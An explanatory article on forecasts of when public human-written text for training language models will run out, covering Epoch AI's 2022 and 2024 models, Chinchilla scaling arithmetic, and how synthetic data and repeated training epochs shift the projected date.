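# How forecasts of when human text runs out have treated synthetic data

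## What a forecast of data exhaustion calculates

Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Most of their training text comes from the public web, and AI developers have enlarged their training datasets far faster than people write new text. A forecast of data exhaustion estimates when those datasets will be as large as the stock of usable public text that humans have written, so that a single training run would use all of it.

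The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its researchers Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published a first projection in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised the paper in June 2024. The revised version contains a fuller model, which is simple enough to rebuild by hand.

### Two curves

One curve is the stock, which is all the human-written text that developers could use for training. Forecasters count it in tokens, the units of text a model processes. A token is often a word or a piece of one and averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words.

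Nobody can measure directly how fast the stock of text grows, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Villalobos and colleagues found that Google's index of web pages has stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people create new pages every day. One explanation is that old pages disappear. Estimates of the share of links that break each year range from 2% to 16%. Meanwhile, the number of internet users grows by 2–4% a year. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a growth rate of between 0 and 10% a year for text on the indexed web.

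The other curve is dataset size, the number of distinct tokens in a training dataset, and it grows much faster. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024, fifty times as many. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a line through about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that datasets grew about 2.4-fold each year (0.38 orders of magnitude).

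The exhaustion date is the year in which projected dataset size equals the projected stock.

Developers sometimes train a model on the same text several times, and each complete pass is an epoch. A model trained for four epochs on one trillion tokens processes four trillion, but its dataset size is still one trillion. Villalobos and colleagues remove low-quality text from the stock, then scale up the rest to account for repeated training. They can compare this effective stock with dataset size as if a model were trained on everything once. In its summary of the 2024 paper, Epoch AI puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

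### From computing power to tokens

The 2024 forecast projects dataset size in two ways and gives them equal weight. The first extends the historical trend. The second derives dataset size from expected training compute, since bigger datasets are of little use without the computing power to train on them.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that forecasters still use. To make a prediction, the model passes each token through its parameters, the adjustable numbers that it consists of. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters, the backward pass, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 in total, and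 for a model with N parameters that reads D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

This fixes the product of model size and data for a given compute budget C, but not how to divide the budget between them. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into bigger models, with data growing only as C to the power 0.27. If that had held up, a hundredfold increase in compute would require about 3.5 times as much text, and exhaustion would be far off.

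It did not hold up when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted scaling laws to the results, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its data. Using three separate methods, they found that data should grow as compute to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54, in step with model size. To test this on a large model, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

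Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and 70 billion parameters give a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. This is the Chinchilla rule, and training by it is compute-optimal: it gets the lowest error from a given budget. (Developers can depart from it in either direction, overtraining with more tokens per parameter or undertraining with fewer.) If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and the budget becomes C = 6 × (D/20) × D. Solving for D gives the formula in the 2024 forecast:

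D = √(20C/6)

The formula gives 1.4 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, as it should. For 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect models to use up the stock, it gives about 410 trillion. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 figures, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spent entirely on compute-optimal training, that budget would require about 41 trillion tokens, which is a tenth of the text for a hundredth of the compute, because the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute.

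Because of the square root, the two projections also have similar growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the square root of five is 2.2, close to the 2.4-fold annual growth in the historical record.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, treats the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb based on real training runs, not a constant derived exactly from the fitted equations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recalculated the ratio under three different counts of the models' parameters and got about 20 each time, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which better text lowered the best ratio. Extrapolating the rule to a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is a bigger stretch, because such a run would use nearly 90,000 times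 the compute of Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty when projecting across many orders of magnitude. All the runs in their analysis used less than one epoch of data, so the rule describes only training on text that isn't repeated.

### How far a wrong number moves the date

Suppose that today's largest datasets hold D₀ tokens and grow by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years they hold D₀ × 10^(gt). If the stock S barely grows, the curves meet when

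t = log₁₀(S/D₀) / g

With 10 trillion tokens in 2024, a stock of 300 trillion and g = 0.38, this comes to 3.9 years, which puts exhaustion close to the 2024 paper's median date of 2028.

Now multiply the stock by some factor k. The logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition, and the date moves back by

log₁₀(k) / g years

At g = 0.38, datasets grow 2.4-fold each year, so doubling the stock of text delays exhaustion by about 0.8 years. Multiplying the stock by five delays it by 1.8 years, and multiplying it by ten delays it by 2.6. A forecaster could be wrong about the amount of text in the world by a factor of ten and still miss the date by less than three years.

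Extra text delays exhaustion by less time when training datasets grow faster, and Epoch AI has published more than one growth rate. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, gives 2.7-fold a year, while its database of models gives 3.7-fold for language.

| Growth of dataset size | g | Delay if the stock is 2 times larger | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold a year (from fivefold growth in compute) | 0.35 | 0.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
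| 2.4-fold (Villalobos and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.7-fold (*AI in 2030*) | 0.43 | 0.7 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 3.7-fold (Epoch AI's database) | 0.57 | 0.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

The same arithmetic applies to demand for data. If the best ratio were 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20, compute-optimal datasets would be larger by a factor of the square root of two, and human text would run out about 0.4 years sooner.

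The 90% interval for the effective stock spans a factor of ten, which moves the exhaustion date by 2.6 years. Epoch AI's 80% interval for that date spans six years, from 2026 to 2032, so a good part of the spread must come from uncertainty about how fast datasets will grow. Villalobos and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.48 for the growth rate, g. In the worked example, exhaustion comes 5.5 years after 2024 at the low end of that interval and 3.1 years after 2024 at the high end.

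The rule is approximate because it assumes that the stock is fixed and that g is constant. If the stock grows, its growth rate must be subtracted from g. For a web that expands by 10% a year, the delay from a tenfold larger stock rises from 2.6 years to 3.0. The compute-based projection also slows after about 2030, which lengthens later delays. The rule can be checked against one of the paper's own estimates. Adding private social media posts and instant messages to a high estimate of the indexed web would roughly triple the raw stock, to about 3,000 trillion tokens. The rule gives a delay of 1.3 years, while Villalobos and colleagues estimate about a year and a half.

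### Where synthetic data could enter

Synthetic data is training data that a model produces by writing new text, rephrasing human text, or generating answers that then pass a check. It could enter the calculation as extra stock, a lower need for human text, or an added demand for compute.

The most obvious way to count synthetic data is to add it to the stock of human text. According to a 2024 news report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day, which is 36.5 trillion words or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Even if every one of those tokens were as useful for training as a good human one, five years of output at that pace would raise a stock of 300 trillion tokens to about 530 trillion and delay the exhaustion date by about eight months. The delay is short because training datasets more than double in size every year, so synthetic data would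 matter much only if the output of useful text grew at a similar pace.

A forecaster could instead leave the stock alone and reduce the demand for human text. If half of what a model reads is synthetic, its developer needs half as much human text, which delays the date exactly as a doubled stock would, by 0.8 years. With nine tenths synthetic, the delay is 2.6 years. These are one-off gains unless the human share keeps falling. In some kinds of training it has already fallen almost to nothing. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason by working through problems with checkable answers: tens of millions of tokens of human-generated data led to trillions of generated ones. (Counting the same synthetic tokens both as new stock and as a reduction in demand would credit them twice.)

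In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated the compute needed to train a new model on text written by an older one, where the new model gets ten times the older one's training compute. To improve the text, the older model works step by step and uses ten times the usual compute for each token it contributes. Generation needs only the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and under the Chinchilla rule the older model is about 3.2 times smaller. Generating each token therefore takes 2 × 10 / 3.2, or a little over 6 FLOP, per parameter of the new model, which is about as much compute as training on that token. Synthetic data would thus double the compute for the whole project. Epoch AI called this very speculative and noted that nobody had yet shown the technique working at scale in frontier pretraining. If the estimate is right, the effect is modest. With a fixed amount of compute, half would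 be left for training, and the dataset would shrink by a factor of √2, which is about five months of growth.

If developers can produce useful synthetic text whenever they are willing to pay for the compute, supply rises with demand, the two curves need never meet, and there is no exhaustion date to report. Epoch AI allowed for this possibility in 2024, and *AI in 2030* went a little further, stating that data "may never become a bottleneck" if synthetic data proves to generalise especially well. A forecaster could still calculate when human text runs out, but that date would no longer mark a limit on training.

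### Exhaustion and slowdown

Even without synthetic data, an exhaustion date is only a claim about quantities of text. To conclude that AI progress will slow when the date arrives, one must also assume that nothing else can replace the missing text and that developers cannot get the same improvement another way.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the forecast, linked data exhaustion to slower progress when he told Fortune (2024) that developers who hit the data constraint "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore", and that scaling had probably been the most important source of better models. The paper is more guarded. It states that full use of public human text would not necessarily hold back scaling at that time, and that developers will likely find other sources of data before then. It also cites an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given performance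 by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, though it leaves open how much of that comes from using data more efficiently. Developers can also keep enlarging models on the same text for a while, with falling returns.

Progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to data. Epoch AI has argued that growth in compute will slow as lead times lengthen, because further scaling requires new data centres and more capacity to make chips. This would delay exhaustion. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the thirtyfold gap in the worked example would take over seven years to close instead of about four.

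## The 2022 forecasts: each text counted once, synthetic data as a caveat

Forecasts of when data would run out followed within months of the Chinchilla paper of March 2022. That July, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in "chinchilla's wild implications", a post on the forum LessWrong, that training data would soon hold back large language models. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the web summary of Epoch AI's first forecast, took this argument as its background.

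### What the Chinchilla formula implied about text

The post relied on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and N and D are again its parameters and training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next token isn't always predictable. For example, "tomorrow is" could be followed by "Monday" or "Tuesday". The second term is the extra error from a finite model, and the third is the extra error from finite data. Making the model bigger shrinks the second term but not the third.

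Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, with A and B both a little over 400. Applying the formula to Gopher and Chinchilla shows why a reader in 2022 would have worried about the supply of text. The table also gives the results with the corrected values that *Chinchilla Scaling* published in 2024.

| | Error from finite size | Error from finite data |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, original values | 0.052 | 0.251 |
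| Chinchilla, original values | 0.083 | 0.163 |
| Gopher, corrected values | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla, corrected values | 0.081 | 0.075 |

With the original values, Gopher's shortage of text added almost five times as much to its loss as its shortage of parameters. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had the 0.251 of loss due to limited text. That is slightly more than Chinchilla's two terms combined, so a larger model could not have matched Chinchilla without more text.

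The corrected values don't support that conclusion. *Chinchilla Scaling* lists nostalgebraist's post among the works that used the faulty values. With the new ones, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters, eight times Gopher's size, would match Chinchilla using only Gopher's text. Gopher was still limited more by its lack of text than by its size, but the original values exaggerated how much a developer loses by running short of text, which made exhaustion look more damaging than it would be.

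nostalgebraist also counted how much text there was. According to Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, the post put all publicly available text data at 3.2 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues report its conclusion differently, as enough high-quality text for a compute-optimal model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. The two figures don't quite match. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model 1.6 times Chinchilla's size needs about 2.2 trillion tokens, while 3.2 trillion would be enough for one 2.3 times its size. Either way, the supply fell far short of what Google's PaLM would have needed. PaLM already had 540 billion parameters, and training a model of that size compute-optimally takes nearly 11 trillion tokens.

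### From a count to a date

In September 2022, during a six-hour paid work trial with Epoch AI, Nardo turned a count of tokens into a forecast by adding a growth rate. Nardo fitted trends to 45 language models published since 2018 and found that the number of training tokens had grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, datasets would reach 3.2 trillion tokens in May 2025, or in December 2023 if developers switched to compute-optimal training. Both dates assume the same supply of text, so the 17-month gap comes entirely from how developers split their compute between model size and data.

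Nardo also predicted that once datasets reached the limit, they would stay at 3.2 trillion tokens and all further growth in compute would go into bigger models. This is undertraining, though Nardo didn't use the word.

The post treats text as free up to 3.2 trillion tokens and unobtainable beyond that. Nardo planned to replace this cutoff with a cost curve, with each further token costing more than the last, and mentioned automatic generation as one way to spend money on data. A commenter, ESRogs, asked for model-generated text to be added to the list of sources and predicted that developers would get around the limit by generating text and checking it before training on it. A forecast with a cost curve that covered model-generated text would have included a price and a quantity for synthetic data, but Epoch AI's forecast, published the following month, included neither.

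### Two stocks of text

The first version of *Will we run out of data?* appeared in October 2022. Villalobos and colleagues counted in words, not tokens, and estimated two stocks. The larger, which they called low-quality, covers nearly everything people write or say in digital form. They estimated it in five ways and combined the results.

| Method | Median estimate, trillions of words |
|---|---|
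| All human speech and writing that a device might process | 146,000 |
| Text that internet users produce | 2,010 |
| Output of YouTube, Twitter and blogs, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 |
| Websites in search indexes | 221 |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 96 |
| Combined | 741 |

The highest estimate is about 1,500 times the lowest, and the 90% interval for the combined figure runs from 69 trillion words to 71,000 trillion. The high estimates come from the two most theoretical methods, which Villalobos and colleagues trusted least. They suggested reading the range as a scale of how much effort goes into collecting text. A single rich company such as Google could very likely collect 100 trillion words, and all the big technology companies together could reach 1,000 trillion. Getting to 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort over several years, including recording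 everyone's text messages, phone calls and video meetings.

The famous date comes from the smaller stock. Developers preferred to train on books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and selected web pages. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that each kind of text had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a paper, years of editing for a Wikipedia article or readers' upvotes for a web page. They used this as their working definition of high quality.

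They then estimated three kinds of text directly:

- Books came to between 0.62 and 1.8 trillion words. This averages two estimates, one from the number of books published each year and one from the 10 to 30 million that exist in digital form, at 100,000 words each.
- Scientific papers came to between 0.6 and 1 trillion words, from up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words.
- Code came to between 0.32 and 4.2 trillion "words", from archives of the public projects on GitHub, after removing the old versions that such archives also store.

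Books, papers and code together make 1.5 to 7 trillion words. Villalobos and colleagues did not count the web text directly. They looked at three existing training datasets (The Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the one Google used for PaLM) and saw that about half of each was scraped from the web. They assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30–50% of a large high-quality dataset and scaled up accordingly. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words, with an interval from 4.6 to 17 trillion. The estimate equals about 11 trillion tokens, three and a half times nostalgebraist's count.

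So the estimate measures how much text developers could collect if they kept to the recipes of 2020–22. It doesn't measure how much good text the web contains. If books, papers and code had made up only a tenth of the recipe, the same method would have given a stock about four times as large without anyone finding a single new page. (Epoch AI dropped the assumption in 2024, which is one reason its date moved to 2028.)

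Neither stock grows quickly. The larger grows by about 7% a year at first, in line with the number of people online, and the smaller by 4–5%, in line with the world economy.

### Two projections and four dates

Villalobos and colleagues projected the demand for text in two ways, both of which they used again in 2024. The historical projection starts from the largest dataset at the time, about 2 trillion words, and doubles it every 15.8 months. That is 1.7-fold growth a year, compared with 2.4-fold in their 2024 version.

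The compute projection relies on an earlier one by Epoch AI, in which the compute used for the largest training run at first doubles every six months. After most likely about eight years, growth begins to slow towards the pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months. Under the Chinchilla rule, datasets double every year when compute doubles every six months.

Two stocks and two projections give four dates, which the paper expresses in decimal years with 90% intervals.

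| | Historical trend | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.55 to 2025.75) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The abstract's main estimate, based on the top row, is that high-quality text would run out "likely before 2026". It estimates that low-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050. The paper's list of key takeaways instead gives 2023 to 2027 for high-quality text, and its conclusion narrows the range for language data as a whole to 2030–2040.

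### Rebuilding the dates

The published median for the first date is the middle of 2024, more than a year earlier than a simple calculation gives. Datasets growing from 2 trillion words to 9 trillion would double 2.2 times, which takes 34 months at 15.8 months per doubling. If that growth is counted from October 2022, when the paper appeared, datasets would use up the stock in August 2025, or towards the end of that year if the stock grows by 4–5% annually. The gap is large compared with the published 90% interval, which covers just over two years.

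Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't easily explain it. Datasets would have had to double about every nine months from October 2022 to reach the limit by mid-2024, which is faster than the fast end of the paper's interval (11.2 months). Alternatively, the stock would have to be about 5 trillion words, close to the bottom of its range.

The starting point may be a better explanation. The largest dataset in Epoch AI's records at the time, at 1.87 trillion words, belonged to FLAN, a Google model from September 2021. Thirty-four months from then is July 2024, almost exactly the published median. Counting from September 2021 also puts the low-quality date in late 2032, close to the published 2032.4, if one ignores growth in the stock. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, because the paper doesn't show how it got from its inputs to its medians. If it is right, the forecast assumed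 that datasets had kept growing through the year before publication, when the largest recorded size hadn't changed.

Of the two 2022 forecasts, Nardo's assumed less than a third as much text as Epoch AI's and a faster growth rate, but still got a later date from the historical trend because it started from a smaller dataset. Nardo's trend line runs through the middle of the 45 models, at about 400 billion tokens in late 2022, while Epoch AI started from the model with the largest training dataset.

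The compute projection is easier to match for high-quality text. Training compute-optimally on 11 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI projected 8 × 10²⁵ for the largest run of 2025, so with a six-month doubling time the largest run would reach the necessary budget around the middle of 2024, a few months after the published date of 2024.1.

For low-quality text, the same method does not reproduce the published date of 2040.5. By the mid-2030s that stock would have roughly doubled, and training on all of it would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. The median compute projection rises from about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 to more than 10³² in 2040. It passes 10³⁰ in about 2034, about six years before the published date. Part of the difference could come from the simulation, since the median of many simulated dates need not fall where two median curves cross, especially when the stock is uncertain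 by a factor of a thousand. Still, the published date is less reliable than one would expect of a figure given to a tenth of a year.

### What the model left out

Villalobos and colleagues already counted only unique text in dataset size, but unlike the effective stock of 2024, their 2022 stock wasn't adjusted upward for repeated training. The exhaustion date is therefore a limit only if developers stop after training on all the text once, and the paper doesn't discuss what they would gain by training on it again. Muennighoff and Rush (2025) later found that with a fixed compute budget, training for up to four epochs on the same text worked almost as well as training on fresh text. Counting four epochs would have quadrupled the 2022 stock and moved the historical-trend date from mid-2024 to early 2027.

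The paper also does not treat undertraining as a choice developers could make. Its compute projection assumes that every future model trains on the compute-optimal amount of text, however scarce text becomes. If it had assumed 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the exhaustion date would have been half a year later. The historical projection already includes some undertraining, because it extends what developers had actually done, and Nardo found that the models of 2018–2022 had used less text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. After the exhaustion date, both projections limit datasets to the size of the stock, and the paper expects progress to slow. It does not include a scenario like Nardo's, in which models keep growing on a fixed amount of text.

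The paper's list of limitations includes two sentences on synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that it "could make the stock of data virtually infinite", but they were uncertain how useful it would be and what it would cost. The November summary adds that a more realistic model would take synthetic data into account, and a footnote mentions that some developers had already trained language models on it. The caveat included no numbers, so it did not change any of the four dates.

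Listing synthetic data under limitations also left readers with two extreme cases, one in which it adds nothing and high-quality text runs out in 2024, and one in which it makes the stock infinite and text never runs out. The paper's growth rates give the cases in between. Datasets double every 15.8 months on the historical trend, so doubling the stock delays the run-out date by 15.8 months.

| Change to the 2022 model | Delay on the historical trend | Delay on the compute projection |
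|---|---|---|
| Four epochs count as fresh text | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | not applicable | 0.5 years |
| Useful synthetic text equal to the whole high-quality stock | 1.3 years | 1 year |

These delays are based on a fixed stock of human text, and allowing for its growth would lengthen them a little. To postpone exhaustion from mid-2024 to 2030 on the historical trend, developers would have needed about 150 trillion words of synthetic text as good as books and papers. Producing that much would take about four years at OpenAI's reported 2024 output of 100 billion words a day, if every word were worth training on. So synthetic data could have made the main estimate wrong by several years without being close to infinite, but only if it was good, and in 2022 its quality was unknown.

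Other limitations in the list could also have moved the dates, nearly all of them later. Models might learn more from each word, or learn from images and video alongside text, which would enlarge the stock. Developers might find automatic ways to pick good text out of the low-quality stock. Slower growth in compute would also delay exhaustion. The 90% intervals reflect uncertainty about quantities in the model, such as the number of digitised books or the rate at which datasets grow, but not the chance that developers would stop behaving as the model assumes.

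### How seriously the forecasters took the dates

The paper and its summary differ in tone. In the paper, Villalobos and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years to training on more data, and infer that AI progress would slow without room for larger datasets. They add that there are significant reasons to doubt their model. In the summary, they say outright that all their conclusions rest on "unrealistic assumptions", namely that trends in the use and production of data will continue and that nobody will make a major advance in data efficiency. They expected such advances if data ran short, because researchers had had little reason to economise on text while it was plentiful.

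Some members of the Epoch AI team also estimated the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. Their combined estimate was about 20%. This was a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low estimates than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of 5% and 80% is 20%, while their ordinary average is 42.5%.

The 20% chance that a lack of data would cause a significant slowdown by 2040 is hard to reconcile with the exhaustion dates if one reads those dates as predictions of trouble. In the paper's forecast, high-quality text would almost certainly run out before 2027, and in one of its two projections even the low-quality stock would run out in the early 2030s. Some of the team's optimism may reflect the possibility that chips or money would run short first. The rest must come from things the model left out, including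 better data efficiency and synthetic data.

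## How much repeated training on the same text is worth

The 2022 forecasts did not count any gain from repeated training on the same text. Counting it requires an estimate of how much each extra pass is worth. For the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues took this estimate from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (May 2023; journal version 2025).

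### What four passes are worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. In some runs they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In others they fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and therefore the compute, and varied only how many of those tokens were unique. These fixed-compute runs show the effect of repetition most directly, because nothing else changes.

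In the largest of these comparisons, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 178 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher with four epochs of 44 billion distinct tokens than when all the tokens were distinct. The common rule that training for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on new text is based on results like this.

The gap is larger when measured in tokens, because loss falls very slowly at this scale. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training on about 149 billion fresh tokens instead of 178 billion would also raise loss by 0.5%. The four epochs were therefore worth about 3.3 times the unique text, rather than four times.

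To cover other numbers of epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula:

D' = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four epochs means R = 3. D' is the effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. R* is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repeats lose their value. It is about 15 in the paper, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

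For four epochs, D'/U = 1 + 15 × (1 − exp(−3/15)) = 3.7. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve.

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.0 | 0 |

A fivefold gain in effective data takes between five and six epochs. The curve flattens visibly after about 16 epochs. Going from 16 to 40 epochs takes two and a half times the compute but adds only 42% more effective data. Later papers often call R* a half-life, which is slightly wrong, since a pass has already lost half its value after about ten repeats.

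If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, training for four epochs delays the exhaustion date by 1.5 years. Even endless repetition, which is worth as much as 16 times the unique text, would delay it by 3.2 years.

### Why another study found harm

In the same week of May, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*. They trained T5 models, which learn to fill in missing stretches of text, for 64 epochs on 537 million tokens or 256 epochs on 134 million. Repetition made the models worse, especially the larger ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage.

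The main difference is the number of epochs. Training on each dataset used about 34 billion tokens in total. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, the larger dataset is worth only 8.5 billion fresh tokens after 64 epochs, and the smaller one 2.1 billion after 256, so the formula would have predicted poor results. Xue and colleagues conceded that the gap would probably be smaller for a developer training on a trillion tokens for ten epochs, a case much more relevant to forecasts.

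The size of the model relative to the text also matters. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that the penalty for repeating text depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. This ratio is about 0.6 for the 8.7-billion-parameter model. For a 200-million-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on 537 million tokens, it is about 23, or 40 times as high.

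This also explains the trouble larger models had. When several models share one dataset, the larger ones have less text per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that, with the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they let the text grow in step with the model, the best number hardly changed. In a forecast, the unique text used for training grows with the models until the supply runs out, then stays fixed while the models keep growing.

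### Can a repeat make a model worse?

The 2023 formula allows the benefit of repeating text to fall to zero, but not below. Real models can overfit, meaning they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and left out most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept such runs in and proposed a different formula:

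L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, with every repeated token counted as new. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token. P is a fitted constant. This version explained 95% of the variation in loss among the training runs that repeated data, while the 2023 formula explained 58%.

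They also refitted R* on their own runs and on those of Muennighoff and colleagues. The fitted value depended heavily on weight decay, a training setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. Weight decay at ten times the standard setting reduced the penalty constant P by about 70%.

| Fit | R* | Effective data after 4 epochs | Epochs for a fivefold gain | Maximum gain |
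|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.75 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 13.97 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, as published | about 15 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 16 |
| The same runs, refitted by Lovelace and colleagues | 23.8 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 24.8 |

The constant R* varies threefold, but the value of four epochs stays between 3.5 and 3.8. An error in R* therefore has little effect on a forecast that counts only a few epochs, but could distort one that relies on dozens.

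Under the penalty formula, if developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, the penalty for a repeat stays the same as models and datasets grow, but the benefit of extra text keeps shrinking. With the fitted values from Lovelace and colleagues, even a second pass would start to do more harm than good somewhere between 25 trillion and 140 trillion unique tokens, depending on the weight decay and the exact size of the model. Human text is expected to run short at dataset sizes in the same range.

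This is an extreme extrapolation, because their repeated runs used at most 800 million unique tokens, and they say they cannot confirm their exponents at frontier scale. But it can't be dismissed. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than any model they trained on repeated text, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.6% of the loss, close to the 0.5% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured.

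The two groups also disagreed about how to spend extra compute once text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended adding epochs faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested both approaches with 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Muennighoff's 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and their own gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one (lower is better). They traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's data. When they refitted those constants to the 2023 runs, the 2023 formula also favoured larger models.

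### Measuring the value directly

Both formulas give the value of a repeat based on a curve fitted to many runs. Chai and Xiong estimated it more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for one epoch on different amounts of fresh text. For each run on repeated text, they then looked up how much fresh text gave the same loss.

A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. After that, the value falls faster than in the 2023 formula. Repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs if the model trains on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 epochs.

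If each repeat is worth half as much as the first pass, five epochs are worth three times the unique text, compared with 4.5 times under the 2023 formula. Ten epochs are worth 5.5 times, compared with 7.8. In both cases, the lower figure makes the exhaustion date about five months earlier. On these measurements, repetition can still make the text worth five times as much, but only for developers who overtrain heavily.

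More compute also eventually stops helping when the amount of text is fixed. In the fit by Chai and Xiong, the best strategy is to increase model size and epochs together until the loss stops falling. That happened after 5.3 epochs with 500 million unique tokens and 5.6 epochs with a billion. Any further compute within the range they tested made the model worse.

All these figures assume that developers repeat everything evenly. In practice they may repeat some sources more than others, and some duplicates survive in web text. Chai and Xiong found that concentrating the repeats on fewer samples raised the loss, as did replaying one part of the dataset several times before moving on to the next. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports a test on a model with 344 million parameters in which repeated documents made up only 10% of the training tokens. At the most damaging number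 of repeats, the model did no better than one trained without repetition on about 67% of the compute. A forecast that multiplies the whole stock of text by a single number doesn't account for uneven repetition.

### Diffusion models and repeated text

Since 2025, several groups have looked for training methods that get more out of the same text when compute is plentiful. The boldest claims concern diffusion language models. Ordinary models are autoregressive, meaning they always predict the next token from the ones before it. A diffusion model instead learns to restore randomly hidden tokens, so it has different tokens to restore on each pass over a text.

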